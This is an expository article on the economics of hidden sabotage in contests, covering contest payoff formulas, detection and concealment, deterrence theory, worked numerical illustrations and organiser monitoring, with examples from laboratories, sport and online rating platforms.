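# Hidden Sabotage in Contests: Detection, Attribution and the Case of Rival AI Projects

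## What is hidden sabotage in a contest?

Sabotage in a contest is the deliberate use of effort or other resources to damage a rival's performance and so improve one's own chance of winning. It happens in offices, laboratories, elections, sport and war, and economists have modelled it since the 1980s. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) repeats a magazine editor's story about a friend who won an office promotion after breaking into the employer's messaging system, reading other people's memos, interfering with shared software and altering colleagues' appointment calendars. The story is third-hand, but the trick is easy to understand. If an altered calendar made a colleague miss a meeting, both the colleague and the boss would probably blame the colleague's memory.

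Sabotage is hidden when the victim does not notice it, takes it for an accident, or knows that someone did it but not who. This makes a penalty less likely, which changes a contestant's choice between working harder and harming a rival.

### The contest and its payoff formula

A contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover to win a prize, such as a job, a licence, a medal or a territory. A losing candidate does not get the campaign money back, and a firm that comes second in a patent race does not get back what it spent on research. Contestants can put resources into productive effort, which improves their own performance, or into sabotage, which lowers a rival's.

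A contest success function is the formula that turns effort and sabotage into each contestant's chance of winning. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) sets out the simplest version, in which a contestant's chance is its own effort divided by the total effort of all contestants. Amegashie accounts for sabotage by subtracting it from the victim's effort before the division.

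Suppose two rivals each put in 10 units of effort, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total, so they start even. If one of them adds 5 units of effort, its chance rises to 15 out of 25, or 60 percent. If it spends the 5 units on sabotage instead, the rival's 10 units shrink to 5, and the saboteur's chance rises to 10 out of 15, or about 67 percent. Sabotage has the advantage here because the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the rivals' efforts, which is not true of every contest model. In the other common type, the rival with the higher output wins, luck plays a part, and a unit of sabotage changes the gap between the rivals by as much as a unit of honest work.

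Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey that shares its main title with Amegashie's overview, put the pieces into one formula for the payoff that contestant *i* can expect:

πᵢ = w₂ + pᵢ(e, s) × Δw − cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ)

Here w₂ is the loser's prize, and Δw is the prize spread, the winner's prize minus the loser's. The chance of winning, pᵢ, depends on everyone's productive effort e and sabotage s. The last term, cᵢ, is the cost of *i*'s own effort and sabotage. If the loser's prize is zero, the spread is 100 and each unit of effort or sabotage costs 1, each rival in the example starts with an expected payoff of 40, which is half of 100 minus 10 for effort. The extra 5 units of effort would raise that to 45, while 5 units of sabotage would instead raise it to about 52.

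A contestant who follows the formula keeps adding sabotage until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

(∂pᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ) × Δw = ∂cᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the sabotage that *i* directs at rival *j*. A larger prize spread raises the left-hand side. So does a contest in which the chance of winning reacts sharply to performance, and Beviá and Corchón (2024), in *Sabotage*, a chapter of their textbook on contests, draw an uncomfortable conclusion from this. A contest that responds strongly to effort may also create a strong incentive for sabotage, so an organiser who wants the best performer to win may have to put up with more of it.

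Sabotage also displaces useful work. In Amegashie's two-player model, where a unit of sabotage takes the same resources as a unit of productive effort, contestants use the same total resources whether or not sabotage is possible. Each unit of sabotage therefore replaces a unit of productive effort, in addition to the damage it does.

### Cheating, punishment and spite

Sabotage in a contest has to lower someone else's performance. A runner who takes a banned drug is cheating but not sabotaging, because the drug only improves the runner's own performance. Sabotage is also cheating when it breaks the rules. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of the boxer Sonny Liston, who allegedly put a substance on his gloves that irritated Muhammad Ali's eyes. Some sabotage breaks no rules, and the usual example is negative campaigning in elections.

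Motive separates sabotage from punishment and spite. Punishers want to uphold a norm or restore fairness, often with no material gain to themselves, while spiteful people enjoy the harm. A saboteur harms a rival to win the prize. The distinction fails when a powerful party can bend the norms. Chowdhury and Gürtler, for example, regard the Burmese junta's "punishment" of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi as sabotage of a political rival.

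A punisher usually wants the target to know about the punishment, because it teaches nothing unless someone connects it with an offence. A saboteur has a different motive, benefits whether or not anyone knows, and would generally prefer to keep the sabotage secret.

Outsiders can seldom be sure of the motive. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). The company later sued the former intern, and TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) gives the company's explanation that the intern was dissatisfied with how resources were allocated. If the allegation is true, the tampering may have been an attempt to get a larger share of those resources, which would make it sabotage, or it may have been simply revenge.

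### Where the models put secrecy

In Chowdhury and Gürtler's account, a single cost term in the payoff formula, c, covers the work of carrying out the sabotage, the cost of hiding it and the punishment if it is detected. They treat retaliation by the victim as a further, indirect cost, and note that a victim can retaliate only after learning who the saboteur is.

Other models are simpler. Amegashie's subtracts as much from a contestant's payoff for sabotage as for honest work, and includes no penalty. In *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024) subtract a fixed amount for each act of sabotage. Anonymity only reduces that amount, since anonymous saboteurs don't risk their reputation, although they may still feel guilty about lying.

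A single cost term is enough for many purposes. It gives the sensible prediction that people commit less sabotage when sabotage costs more, which is the logic Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. But c combines costs that behave differently. Spending more on concealment lowers the chance of punishment, so one part of c falls as another rises. A careful saboteur who spends a lot to stay hidden and a reckless one who risks a heavy fine can have the same total cost, but a new camera or a harsher fine would affect them differently. The punishment also isn't fixed, because it depends on what the victim sees, believes and decides, and the victim is a player in the contest too.

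### From the act to the penalty

Before a victim can penalise a saboteur, the victim must notice the damage, recognise it as deliberate, trace it to someone and choose to respond. A case in a cancer laboratory at the University of Michigan slowly went through all four steps.

A doctoral student's experiments kept failing. She seemed to be repeating the same mistakes, and when she corrected them, new ones appeared, according to The Scientist's *Two counts of misconduct*. She grew more suspicious after the experiments worked in another laboratory. She had noticed the damage before she recognised it as deliberate.

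Persuading others took longer. Ross (2011), the head of the laboratory, described the case to a US advisory board on biosecurity. On the day the student showed her a flask that reeked of alcohol, Ross called ten professors for advice, and her colleagues thought the student was probably sabotaging herself. University officials also considered the student a likely culprit and had Ross send her to a therapist. A police detective gave the student a lie detector test, which she passed. In April 2010, cameras recorded a postdoctoral researcher tampering with her materials, and he confessed. Ross wrote that he was "the only unsuspected lab member". Maher (2010), in *Research integrity*, a feature for *Nature*, attributes his actions to a wish to get ahead, which makes this sabotage and not spite.

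Although his confession was on record, his penalty depended on other people's decisions. The state charged him with a felony, his lawyer got it reduced to a misdemeanour, and he found another research job in Ohio before the case ended. The judge imposed probation and restitution, which Ross put at $30,000. In January 2011 Ross was still asking whether the federal Office of Research Integrity should count such acts as scientific misconduct. That April the office's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2011) announced final action against him, and Scientific American's *Lab Sabotage* reports that he was barred from federally funded research for three years.

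A saboteur can escape at any of the four steps:

| Step towards a penalty | How the saboteur escapes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The victim notices the damage | The damage is too small or too gradual to stand out | Undetected |
| The victim recognises it as deliberate | It looks like bad luck, a technical fault or the victim's own mistake | Undetected |
| The victim traces it to someone | Nobody can say who did it, or suspicion falls on the wrong person | Unattributed |
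| The victim chooses to respond | The victim knows the culprit but lacks proof, lacks power or prefers silence | Unpunished, and often unacknowledged |

The labels in the last column are easy to confuse. Sabotage is undetected as long as the victim and the organiser do not realise it happened, even if the damage is obvious. It is unattributed when they know that someone did it but cannot say who with enough confidence to act. It is unacknowledged when neither the victim nor the saboteur admits it in public, though both may know exactly what happened. In that case, the victim can still penalise the saboteur by retaliating just as quietly.

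The steps also give a fuller version of the expected penalty, the part of the cost term that depends on getting caught:

expected penalty = P(notice) × P(recognise) × P(trace) × P(respond) × loss

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having succeeded. If every step has an 80 percent chance and the loss is 100, the saboteur expects to lose about 41. If better concealment cuts the chance of tracing from 80 to 20 percent, the expected loss falls to about 10. Cutting the chance of noticing to 20 percent instead would have the same effect, so the two changes would be indistinguishable in a model with a single cost term.

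Unnoticed sabotage and untraced sabotage affect the victim very differently. A victim who notices nothing keeps wasting effort, as the Michigan student did on experiments that someone else was ruining. A victim who notices the damage but cannot trace it installs cameras, changes the locks and perhaps accuses an innocent person. The formula leaves out the harm of a false accusation because it falls on someone other than the saboteur.

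The number of rivals also affects how easily a victim can identify the saboteur. In a contest between two, the victim of deliberate damage can see who stands to gain, though motive isn't proof. Riedl and colleagues point out that with more contestants, damage to one improves the chances of all the others. The innocent rivals then have much the same motive as the guilty one.

### Why field data are scarce

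Sabotage is hard to study and to punish because it is usually secret. Amegashie calls it "typically an illegal and hidden activity", and Chowdhury and Gürtler found in 2015 that there were almost no field studies outside sport. One early exception was indirect. Drago and Garvey surveyed Australian employees in 1998 and found that they helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. Withholding help is related to sabotage but milder, and perhaps easier to admit to. *Nature*'s report on the Michigan case, in a passage quoted in The Ann Arbor Chronicle's *UM* (2010), found few firm numbers on sabotage in scientific laboratories and concluded from conversations with researchers that most cases go unreported or unpoliced.

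Most of the evidence therefore comes from sport and laboratory experiments. In sport, officials watch the contest and keep records. British horse racing produced 2,564 allegations of interference with a rival horse or jockey in 2010 and 847 guilty verdicts, according to figures Amegashie takes from a study by Brown and Chowdhury. Even with officials watching, only about a third of the allegations led to a guilty verdict. But these records contain only what somebody saw, so they are a poor guide to sabotage that stays hidden. Some measures also define sabotage very broadly. For example, one study of Spanish football treats a larger number of defenders in the starting line-up as evidence of more sabotage.

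In an experiment, by contrast, the researcher sees every act, including those hidden from the other participants, and can vary the chance of detection. But experiments are artificial. Amegashie reports that Harbring and Irlenbusch found less sabotage when their instructions described the participants as employer and employees and called the harmful act "sabotage". If wording alone can change behaviour that much, the exact quantities from experiments are not a safe guide to settings where careers or national security are at stake.

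Online platforms are a third source, since they log acts that are anonymous to other users. Riedl and colleagues obtained ten years of records, covering 38 million ratings, from Threadless, a site where designers compete to have their T-shirts printed and rate one another's entries from zero to five stars. The researchers compared the ratings each designer gave in weeks when they were competing with those they gave in other weeks, adjusting for the quality of each entry.

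On average, competitors gave zero stars slightly less often than designers with nothing at stake. The sabotage showed up only when the researchers separated designers by skill. The strongest designers were up to 6 percent more likely to give zero stars to other strong designers when competing against them. After the site doubled its prize from $500 to $1,000 in 2005, the chance that a competitor gave a zero rose by 2.2 percentage points relative to non-competitors, consistent with the payoff formula. The researchers estimate that sabotage changed the winner in 12 percent of the contests. But a rival's zero can also be an honest opinion of a bad T-shirt, so even with a complete record of who had rated whom, the researchers could identify sabotage only as a probability.

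## How does the chance of being caught change the amount of sabotage?

Better detection reduces sabotage by raising the expected penalty. Under Chowdhury and Gürtler's condition, a contestant adds sabotage until the downsides of one more unit, including the expected penalty, equal its benefit. The size of the reduction depends on whether the penalty grows with the damage and on what the rival is doing at the same time.

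### Certainty and severity

Beccaria and Bentham wrote about the economics of punishment in the eighteenth century. Economists then mostly left the subject alone until the late 1960s, as Polinsky and Shavell recount in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005). The revival began with Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968 and treats an offence as a gamble. Someone who gains Y from an offence, and who with probability p suffers a punishment worth f, has an expected utility of

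EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the person values each amount of money. People commit the offence if this is more than they could get by using their time and resources in some other way. Raising either p, the certainty of punishment, or f, its severity, makes the offence less attractive.

For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, the expression simplifies to Y − pf. The chance of punishment, p, and its size, f, then matter only through their product, so a 10 percent chance of losing 50 deters as much as a 5 percent chance of losing 100. Becker concluded that a state facing risk-neutral offenders could save money by catching fewer of them and punishing those few more harshly, because police and courts cost money while a fine only moves it from one person to another. In the extreme case, almost nobody would be caught and the fines would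 be enormous. Becker thought the same saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction.

The trade-off changes for people who care about risk. Suppose a saboteur has 100 to lose and values money by its square root, a standard way to represent dislike of risk. A 10 percent chance of losing 50 is then as bad as a certain loss of about 5.8, and a 5 percent chance of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of about 9.8. A harsher penalty therefore deters this person more than a higher chance of being caught. The reverse holds for people who enjoy risk.

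Judges have long believed that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. In Becker's framework, this implies that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. Early estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, based on seven serious crimes across American states, including burglary, robbery and car theft, also suggested that certainty matters more. But a scientist or government considering sabotage may not have the same attitude to risk as people who commit those crimes.

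The size of a penalty is also limited. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth, and a researcher can lose a career only once. When the penalty is at its limit, only a higher chance of detection can raise the expected penalty.

Becker's model also treats the offender's gain, Y, as independent of what anyone else does. In a contest, however, the gain from sabotage depends on how hard the rival works and how much sabotage the rival commits. A change in the chance of detection alters both players' behaviour at once, so working out its effect requires a model that includes both.

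### A two-player illustration

The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers. The closest published model is in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which also has two players and sabotage with a multiplicative rather than subtractive effect.

Two players compete for a prize V. Player *i* chooses productive effort eᵢ and sabotage sᵢ, and wins with probability

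pᵢ = eᵢ(1 + sᵢ) / [eᵢ(1 + sᵢ) + eⱼ(1 + sⱼ)]

Sabotage here divides the rival's effort, although it appears in the formula as a multiplier on the saboteur's own. Dividing the top and bottom by (1 + sᵢ)(1 + sⱼ) rewrites the probability as a contest between eᵢ/(1 + sⱼ) and eⱼ/(1 + sᵢ). One unit of sabotage halves the rival's effective effort, and four units cut it to a fifth.

Each player's expected payoff is

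πᵢ = pᵢV − eᵢ − k × sᵢ, with k = c + θF

A unit of effort costs 1. A unit of sabotage costs k = c + θF, where c is the direct cost of carrying it out and θF is the expected penalty. F is the penalty, and θ is the chance that a unit of sabotage brings it. Each unit is easiest to think of as a separate act with its own risk. The single number θ covers the whole chain of events, from noticing the damage to punishing the right person.

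An extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/eᵢ, and an extra unit of sabotage raises it by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 + sᵢ). Multiplying each by V and setting it equal to its cost gives

eᵢ = V × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and 1 + sᵢ = V × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k

If both players face the same k, they make the same choices, and each wins half the time. Since ½ × ½ = ¼, the equilibrium is

e = V/4, s = V/(4k) − 1, payoff = k

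Neither player can do better by changing effort, sabotage or both, or by dropping out. The result holds when k is at most V/4. Above that level sabotage isn't worthwhile, so neither player commits any and each earns V/4.

With a prize of 100, a direct cost of 5 and a penalty of 50, the numbers come out as follows:

| Chance of detection per unit, θ | Full cost per unit, k | Sabotage by each player, s | Share of rival's effort destroyed | Spending on sabotage, including expected penalties | Payoff to each player |
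|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.5 | 60% | 15 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 0.67 | 40% | 10 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 25 |

Both players gain when both are easier to catch. Each puts 25 into effort in every row, and each wins half the time because their sabotage cancels out. Only their spending on sabotage changes, falling from 20 each at θ = 0 to nothing at θ = 0.4.

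Minchuk, Keren and Hadad (2018), in *Sabotaging in contests with monitoring efforts*, reach a similar conclusion in a model with a regulator. The regulator first decides how closely to monitor each contestant. The contestants then choose how much to sabotage and, finally, how much productive effort to make. Monitoring can leave both the regulator and the contestants better off.

The first small increase in detection reduces sabotage the most. Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 removes 2.5 units of sabotage per player, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 removes only 0.67. The number of saboteurs caught is a poor guide to how well detection is working. The expected number of detections per player is 0.15 at θ = 0.1 and about 0.13 at θ = 0.2. It is zero at both ends of the table, because sabotage can't be detected at the lowest θ and nobody sabotages at the highest.

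Productive effort stays at 25 throughout. In Amegashie's model, by contrast, each unit of sabotage displaces a unit of honest work, because the two draw on the same resources and more of one raises the cost of the other. Here their costs are separate. Minchuk's *Rent-seeking contest with two forms of sabotaging efforts* compares sabotage that lowers the rival's chance of winning with sabotage that raises the rival's cost of effort, and finds that only the second kind changes how much effort people make. Minchuk concludes that a contest designer should monitor only that kind. This is reasonable advice for a designer who values effort for its own sake, but it doesn't suit the contestants in the table, whose payoff is five times higher with monitoring even though their effort is unchanged, or an employer who needs finished work as well as effort.

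An organiser could also reduce sabotage by cutting the prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace this proposal to Edward Lazear, one of the economists who first modelled sabotage in contests, but note that people work less for a smaller prize. In the illustration, cutting the prize from 100 to 20 at θ = 0 ends sabotage but lowers each player's effort from 25 to 5. The organiser may not lose by this, because with the prize of 100 the rival's sabotage reduces each player's 25 units of effort to the same 5 units of useful work. Once the prize exceeds 4k, raising it further only adds effort that the rival destroys. A model that Amegashie published in 2012 has a similar threshold, up to which a larger prize brings more productive effort and no sabotage, and beyond which it brings only more sabotage.

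Making sabotage harder to carry out works as well as making it easier to detect, because c and θF enter k in the same way. Amegashie repeats Lazear's example of the American telephone company AT&T, which before its break-up usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries rather than from head-office staff, apparently because head-office rivals sabotaged one another more. Candidates who work in different cities have fewer chances to ruin each other's work, whatever the chance of being caught.

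On the benefit side of the condition, p(1 − p) is largest when the rivals are evenly matched, so an extra unit of sabotage is worth most in a close contest. Liu and colleagues likewise find that sabotage can be heavier when the players are similarly productive. Brown and Chowdhury's field evidence from British racing offers some support. They found more interference between horses and jockeys in handicap races, where better horses carry extra weight to even out the odds, than in other races. A level of policing that is enough for a lopsided contest can therefore be too low for a close one.

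### Why each rival still wants to hide

So far the players have had no control over θ. In practice, saboteurs work hard to lower it by using someone else's login, wiping records or choosing damage that looks like an accident. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that offenders' efforts to avoid being caught matter as much in practice as the state's efforts to catch them, and that theorists have mostly neglected the offenders' side.

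Suppose both players start at θ = 0.1, so that k is 10 and each earns 10. One of them finds a way to cut θ to 0.06, which lowers its k to 8. It now commits about 2.1 units of sabotage, while the rival commits 1.5. It wins 56 percent of the time and earns about 14.2, and the rival's payoff drops to about 5.1. If the rival hides equally well, they are even again, but both commit more sabotage than at the start and each earns 8.

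| | Rival stays at k = 10 | Rival hides, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player stays at k = 10** | 10 for each | 5.1 for the player, 14.2 for the rival |
| **Player hides, k = 8** | 14.2 for the player, 5.1 for the rival | 8 for each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both act selfishly. Two postdocs who share a laboratory would both gain from a camera over the bench, but each would gain even more from being the only one who knew where its blind spot was.

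The dilemma arises only when the burden of hiding is small. Before subtracting that burden, a player gains about 2.9 by hiding if the rival also hides, and about 4.2 if the rival doesn't. If the burden is below 2.9, both players hide and both end up worse off than if neither had. If it is between 2.9 and 4.2, hiding is worthwhile only when the other player isn't hiding, so one may hide while the other accepts the disadvantage. Above 4.2, hiding isn't worthwhile for either player. An organiser can therefore help both contestants by making concealment more burdensome, even if this catches no more of the players who still hide.

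These payoffs assume that each player knows how well hidden the other is before choosing effort and sabotage. That is a strong assumption, since good concealment is itself hard to see. But a player can gain from better concealment even without it. A player who secretly lowered its k to 8, while the rival carried on as before, would earn about 13.6 instead of 10. In a single contest, the players have no reason to hold back, although rivals who meet repeatedly may.

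Harsher penalties can make the problem worse because they give saboteurs more reason to hide what they do. A disguise that lowers θ from 0.1 to 0.06 saves a saboteur 2 per unit of sabotage if the penalty is 50, and 4 if it is 100. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) find a similar effect among firms that illegally agree to fix prices. When fines rise, the firms spend more on avoiding detection and are less likely to be caught, so they may overcharge their customers by more than before. In their model this happens only if the authorities run a leniency programme, which offers lighter treatment to firms that confess, so the result does not show that higher fines usually increase the harm. But a victim or organiser who raises F cannot assume that θ will stay the same.

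### When any sabotage brings the same penalty

In the illustration, every additional unit of sabotage adds to the expected penalty. Many real penalties don't increase with the amount of sabotage. An employer may dismiss anyone caught tampering with a colleague's work, whether the tampering delayed that work by an afternoon or a year.

Suppose instead that a player who commits any amount of sabotage faces a fixed chance q of a fixed penalty F. The penalty then affects whether the player sabotages but not how much, because once the player has decided to sabotage, each unit adds only its direct cost of 5.

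When neither player sabotages, each puts in 25 units of effort and earns 25. If one player alone switches to sabotage, its best plan is about 19 units of effort and 2.8 units of sabotage. It then wins 74 percent of the time and earns about 41.3 before any penalty, a gain of 16.3. Mutual abstention is therefore stable only if the expected penalty, qF, is at least about 16.3. With F at 50, the organiser would have to catch about one saboteur in three.

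A weaker threat can leave both players worse off than no threat. If both sabotage, each still commits 4 units, as many as with no penalty, and earns 5 − qF. A 10 percent chance of losing 50 therefore reduces each player's payoff from 5 to zero without preventing any damage. When the same 10 percent chance applied to each unit separately, it cut sabotage from 4 units to 1.5 and raised the payoff from 5 to 10.

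When the expected penalty lies between 5 and 16.3, there is no stable outcome in which both players' choices are certain. If both abstain, either one gains by sabotaging. If both sabotage, either one would rather drop out. If only one sabotages, at least one of them wants to switch. The players therefore have to choose unpredictably, and an observer would see sabotage in some contests and not in others, even though the incentives were the same.

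Wu and Bayer (2025) model a similar fixed-penalty case in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems*. In their model, a team either cheats or does not, cheating makes its effort more effective, and an audit has a fixed chance of detecting the cheating, which leads to a fixed fine. The study was funded by the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping research fund and has more to do with doping than sabotage, but in a contest decided by ratios, doubling one's own effort changes the chance of winning as much as halving the rival's.

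In a version of their model with one-member teams and a prize of 100, cheating doubles the effect of effort. Before any fine, it adds 19.4 to a player's payoff when the rival is clean and 13.9 when the rival cheats too. Both players cheat if the expected fine is below 13.9, and neither does if it is above 19.4. Between those values, one player can cheat while the other stays clean, or both can choose at random whether to cheat. Two equally able rivals under the same rules may therefore behave differently even if neither is more honest than the other.

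The effect of a penalty also depends on who pays it. In Wu and Bayer's full model, each contestant has a manager, such as a coach or an executive, who takes a share of the prize. If the contestant alone pays the fine, the manager always favours cheating. Moving part of the fine to the manager gives the manager a reason to object, but it also lowers the contestant's fine. In theory, the change therefore reduces cheating when fines are high and can increase it when they are low.

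Wu and Bayer tested this with 248 participants in a laboratory in Adelaide. The prize was 90 and the chance of detection was 25 percent. In theory, the effect of sharing the fine reverses at a fine of 60, and the experiment used fines on either side of that, 55 and 65. Sharing the fine of 65 reduced cheating, as predicted. Sharing the fine of 55 should have raised the cheating rate from 50 to 75 percent, but no such increase occurred, even with lower fines in two further treatments. Sharing the penalty looks safer in practice than in theory, at least when an experimenter has set the fines and explained them to everyone.

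### Marginal deterrence

A penalty that is the same for all sabotage can stop people from starting, but it gives those who have started no reason to limit how much they do. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published 1970) called this missing incentive marginal deterrence. If a thief loses a hand whether he steals five dollars or five thousand, he might as well steal five thousand.

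The per-unit penalty in the illustration provides marginal deterrence because every extra act raises the expected fine by θF. Under the fixed penalty, a lone saboteur destroys about 74 percent of the rival's effort, regardless of the size of the fine. Polinsky and Shavell describe the per-unit principle with a factory that pollutes a lake. If each gallon of waste does $100 of damage, and the expected fine rises from $100 for one gallon to $500 for five, the factory has the right incentive at every gallon.

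When penalties have a maximum, making them rise with the damage requires keeping the penalty for small acts below that maximum. This may mean a light penalty for petty sabotage, and therefore more of it. Polinsky and Shavell show that grading penalties this way can still be worthwhile, because some people who would have committed the worse act commit the milder one instead.

*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) adds that the argument for steeper grading depends on all the acts being equally easy to detect. If the authorities can direct their efforts at particular acts, the best sanction is the same for every act, and a higher chance of detection can make the expected punishment greater for serious acts. Polinsky and Shavell's example is a police force that devotes more resources to catching kidnappers who kill their victims than to catching those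 who don't. A laboratory could do the same by investigating a ruined year of experiments more thoroughly than a missing reagent.

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, conclude that the law should permit some very minor acts. In their model, the authorities monitor all levels of a harmful activity at the same rate but can prosecute and punish each level differently.

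In 2009, a rule change in judo let each fighter commit one defensive foul without a penalty. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter compared 1,422 fights from the world championships before and after the change, and found considerably more such fouls afterwards. Amegashie reports that they also surveyed 115 spectators and found that fouls made the fights less enjoyable. So people do respond to the penalty for sabotage, and leaving a first offence unpunished has a drawback even if it is good policy overall. But judo fouls happen in front of referees, and the rule changed only the penalty, not the chance of detection, so the result is little evidence about sabotage that nobody sees.

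Evidence on marginal deterrence comes from criminal law. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, combined the sentences of a representative sample of American prisoners with data on the states' maximum punishments and monitoring costs over 50 years. Crimes tended to be less severe where sanctions rose more steeply with the severity of the crime, as the theory predicts. States differ in many other ways, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment's.

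### Where the illustration could mislead

The table assumes that players are risk-neutral. A saboteur who dislikes risk would treat a small chance of a disastrous penalty as worse than a certain loss of θF, and so would commit less sabotage than the table shows, while one who enjoys risk would commit more. Saboteurs' attitude to risk also determines whether an organiser with a limited budget should spend it on better detection or harsher penalties, a choice that makes no difference to the players in the table.

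Detection is linear in the illustration, so twice as much sabotage brings twice the expected number of penalties. Stigler's formula for repeated offences differs slightly. If each act has a chance p of being detected, the chance of at least one detection in n acts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Four acts at 10 percent each give 34 percent, a little less than the 40 percent found by adding the four chances. If the first detection ends the matter, later acts add less to the expected penalty than earlier ones. But investigators learn an offender's habits, so p rises after each arrest. Stigler concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to make a few very large attempts instead of many small ones. A saboteur who can do all the damage in one act, at no greater risk than a small act, is in the fixed-penalty case even if the rules grade penalties carefully.

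The prize is also fixed and unrelated to the penalty. If a saboteur who gets caught forfeits the prize, as in many sports, a larger prize increases both the temptation to sabotage and the loss from being caught. Sabotage can also shrink the prize itself. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a model by Beviá and Corchón in which contestants share their joint output, so a saboteur gains a larger share of a smaller total. In the sabotage models Chowdhury and Gürtler survey, the players' chances of winning always add up to a fixed total, usually 1, but they think this assumption may be wrong for a patent race. Two laboratories that sabotage each other may both fail to invent anything, in which case the table would understate their losses.

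The most serious simplification for hidden sabotage concerns blame. The victim in the illustration makes no decisions. Either the penalty falls on the saboteur or nothing happens, and an innocent player never suffers. Polinsky and Shavell show what mistakes do to deterrence. If guilty people escape with probability ε₁ after detection, and innocent people suffer a wrongful penalty with probability ε₂, the expected penalty deters only as much as

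(1 − ε₁ − ε₂) × p × f

would deter without mistakes. It is easy to see why letting the guilty go weakens deterrence. Punishing the innocent weakens it too, because someone who may suffer the penalty anyway has less to gain by behaving well. With 20 percent wrongful escapes and 10 percent wrongful penalties, the threat loses 30 percent of its force.

The illustration also has only two players. With more rivals, the saboteur shares the benefit of the damage with the others, and Amegashie's simulations of large contests produced no sabotage. But if the victim cannot tell the rivals apart, θ falls along with the saboteur's gain, and the amount of sabotage could rise or fall.

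## When does monitoring by an organiser deter secret cheating?

In the usual economics of crime, the authorities deter offenders through monitoring and sanctions. Curry and Mongrain (2009), in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, point out that a tournament organiser has a third tool, the prizes, which determine both what a cheat can gain and what a cheat can lose if the organiser withholds the prize. A rank-order tournament is a contest in which only the finishing order counts, so a narrow win earns the same prize as an easy one.

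Most of these models are about doping and similar cheating. With two rivals, the mathematics is often the same as for sabotage, but sabotage has a victim who may notice it, such as a cyclist whose wheel a rival has loosened.

### Disqualification and the forfeited prize

An original example with invented numbers shows how much deterrence depends on what happens to a forfeited prize. Two equally good players compete for a prize worth 1. If both are honest or both cheat, each wins half the time. If only one cheats, that player wins with probability 0.7. The organiser catches each cheater with probability q, independently of the other player, and disqualifies anyone it catches. There is no other penalty, and the organiser never accuses an honest player.

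Suppose the organiser keeps a forfeited prize. Against an honest rival, a cheat gets 0.7 × (1 − q) and an honest player gets 0.5, so honesty by both is stable if q is at least 0.286. Against a cheating rival, an honest player gets only 0.3, because catching the rival doesn't help the honest player. Cheating too gives 0.5 × (1 − q), which is better if q is below 0.4. When q is between 0.286 and 0.4, therefore, each player does best to cheat only if they expect the other to cheat.

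If the prize instead passes to the other player, unless the organiser has caught that player too, a cheat facing an honest rival gets the same as before. But an honest player facing a cheat now gets 0.3 + 0.7q. If both players cheat, each gets 0.5 × (1 − q²), so cheating against a cheat is better than honesty only if q is below about 0.243.

| Chance of catching a cheat, q | Organiser keeps a forfeited prize | Prize passes to an uncaught rival |
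|---|---|---|
| Below 0.243 | Both cheat | Both cheat |
| 0.243 to 0.286 | Both cheat | One cheats, or both choose at random |
| 0.286 to 0.4 | Both honest or both cheat | Both honest |
| Above 0.4 | Both honest | Both honest |

The organiser needs to catch 40 percent of cheats in one case and about 29 percent in the other to be sure of an honest contest. Curry and Mongrain reach the same conclusion more generally. Contests can have several equilibria because the return to cheating depends on what others do. Giving first prize to the best performer who did not cheat makes multiple equilibria less of a problem and reduces the monitoring needed.

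They also recommend monitoring the winner more than the loser. In the example, checking the loser first would be pointless, since a loser has no prize to forfeit. Nor would the organiser need to check a runner-up who inherits the prize. Without that check, two cheats would each get 0.5 whatever q is, and an honest player facing a cheat would still get 0.3 + 0.7q, so cheating by both would be stable only if q were below 0.286. Some organisers might still hesitate to give the prize to an unchecked runner-up.

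### Joint audits and uneven rivals

An organiser can check each player at random or check everyone at once. *Cheating in contests* (Gilpatric, 2011) compares the two in a model where two players choose how hard to work and whether to cheat. According to Wu and Bayer, it finds that checking everyone at once deters cheating better. *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank-Order Tournaments* (Stowe and Gilpatric, 2010) finds the same when players choose only whether to cheat.

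Suppose q is 0.25, the prize passes to an uncaught rival and both players choose at random whether to cheat. Each player cheats 80 percent of the time if the organiser checks them separately, but only 20 percent if it checks them jointly, even though the number of checks is the same. With separate checks, a player who cheats may escape while the organiser catches the other cheating, and so win the prize. Joint checks remove that chance. The audit rate needed to end cheating altogether is 0.286 either way, so joint checks are most useful to an organiser who cannot audit that often.

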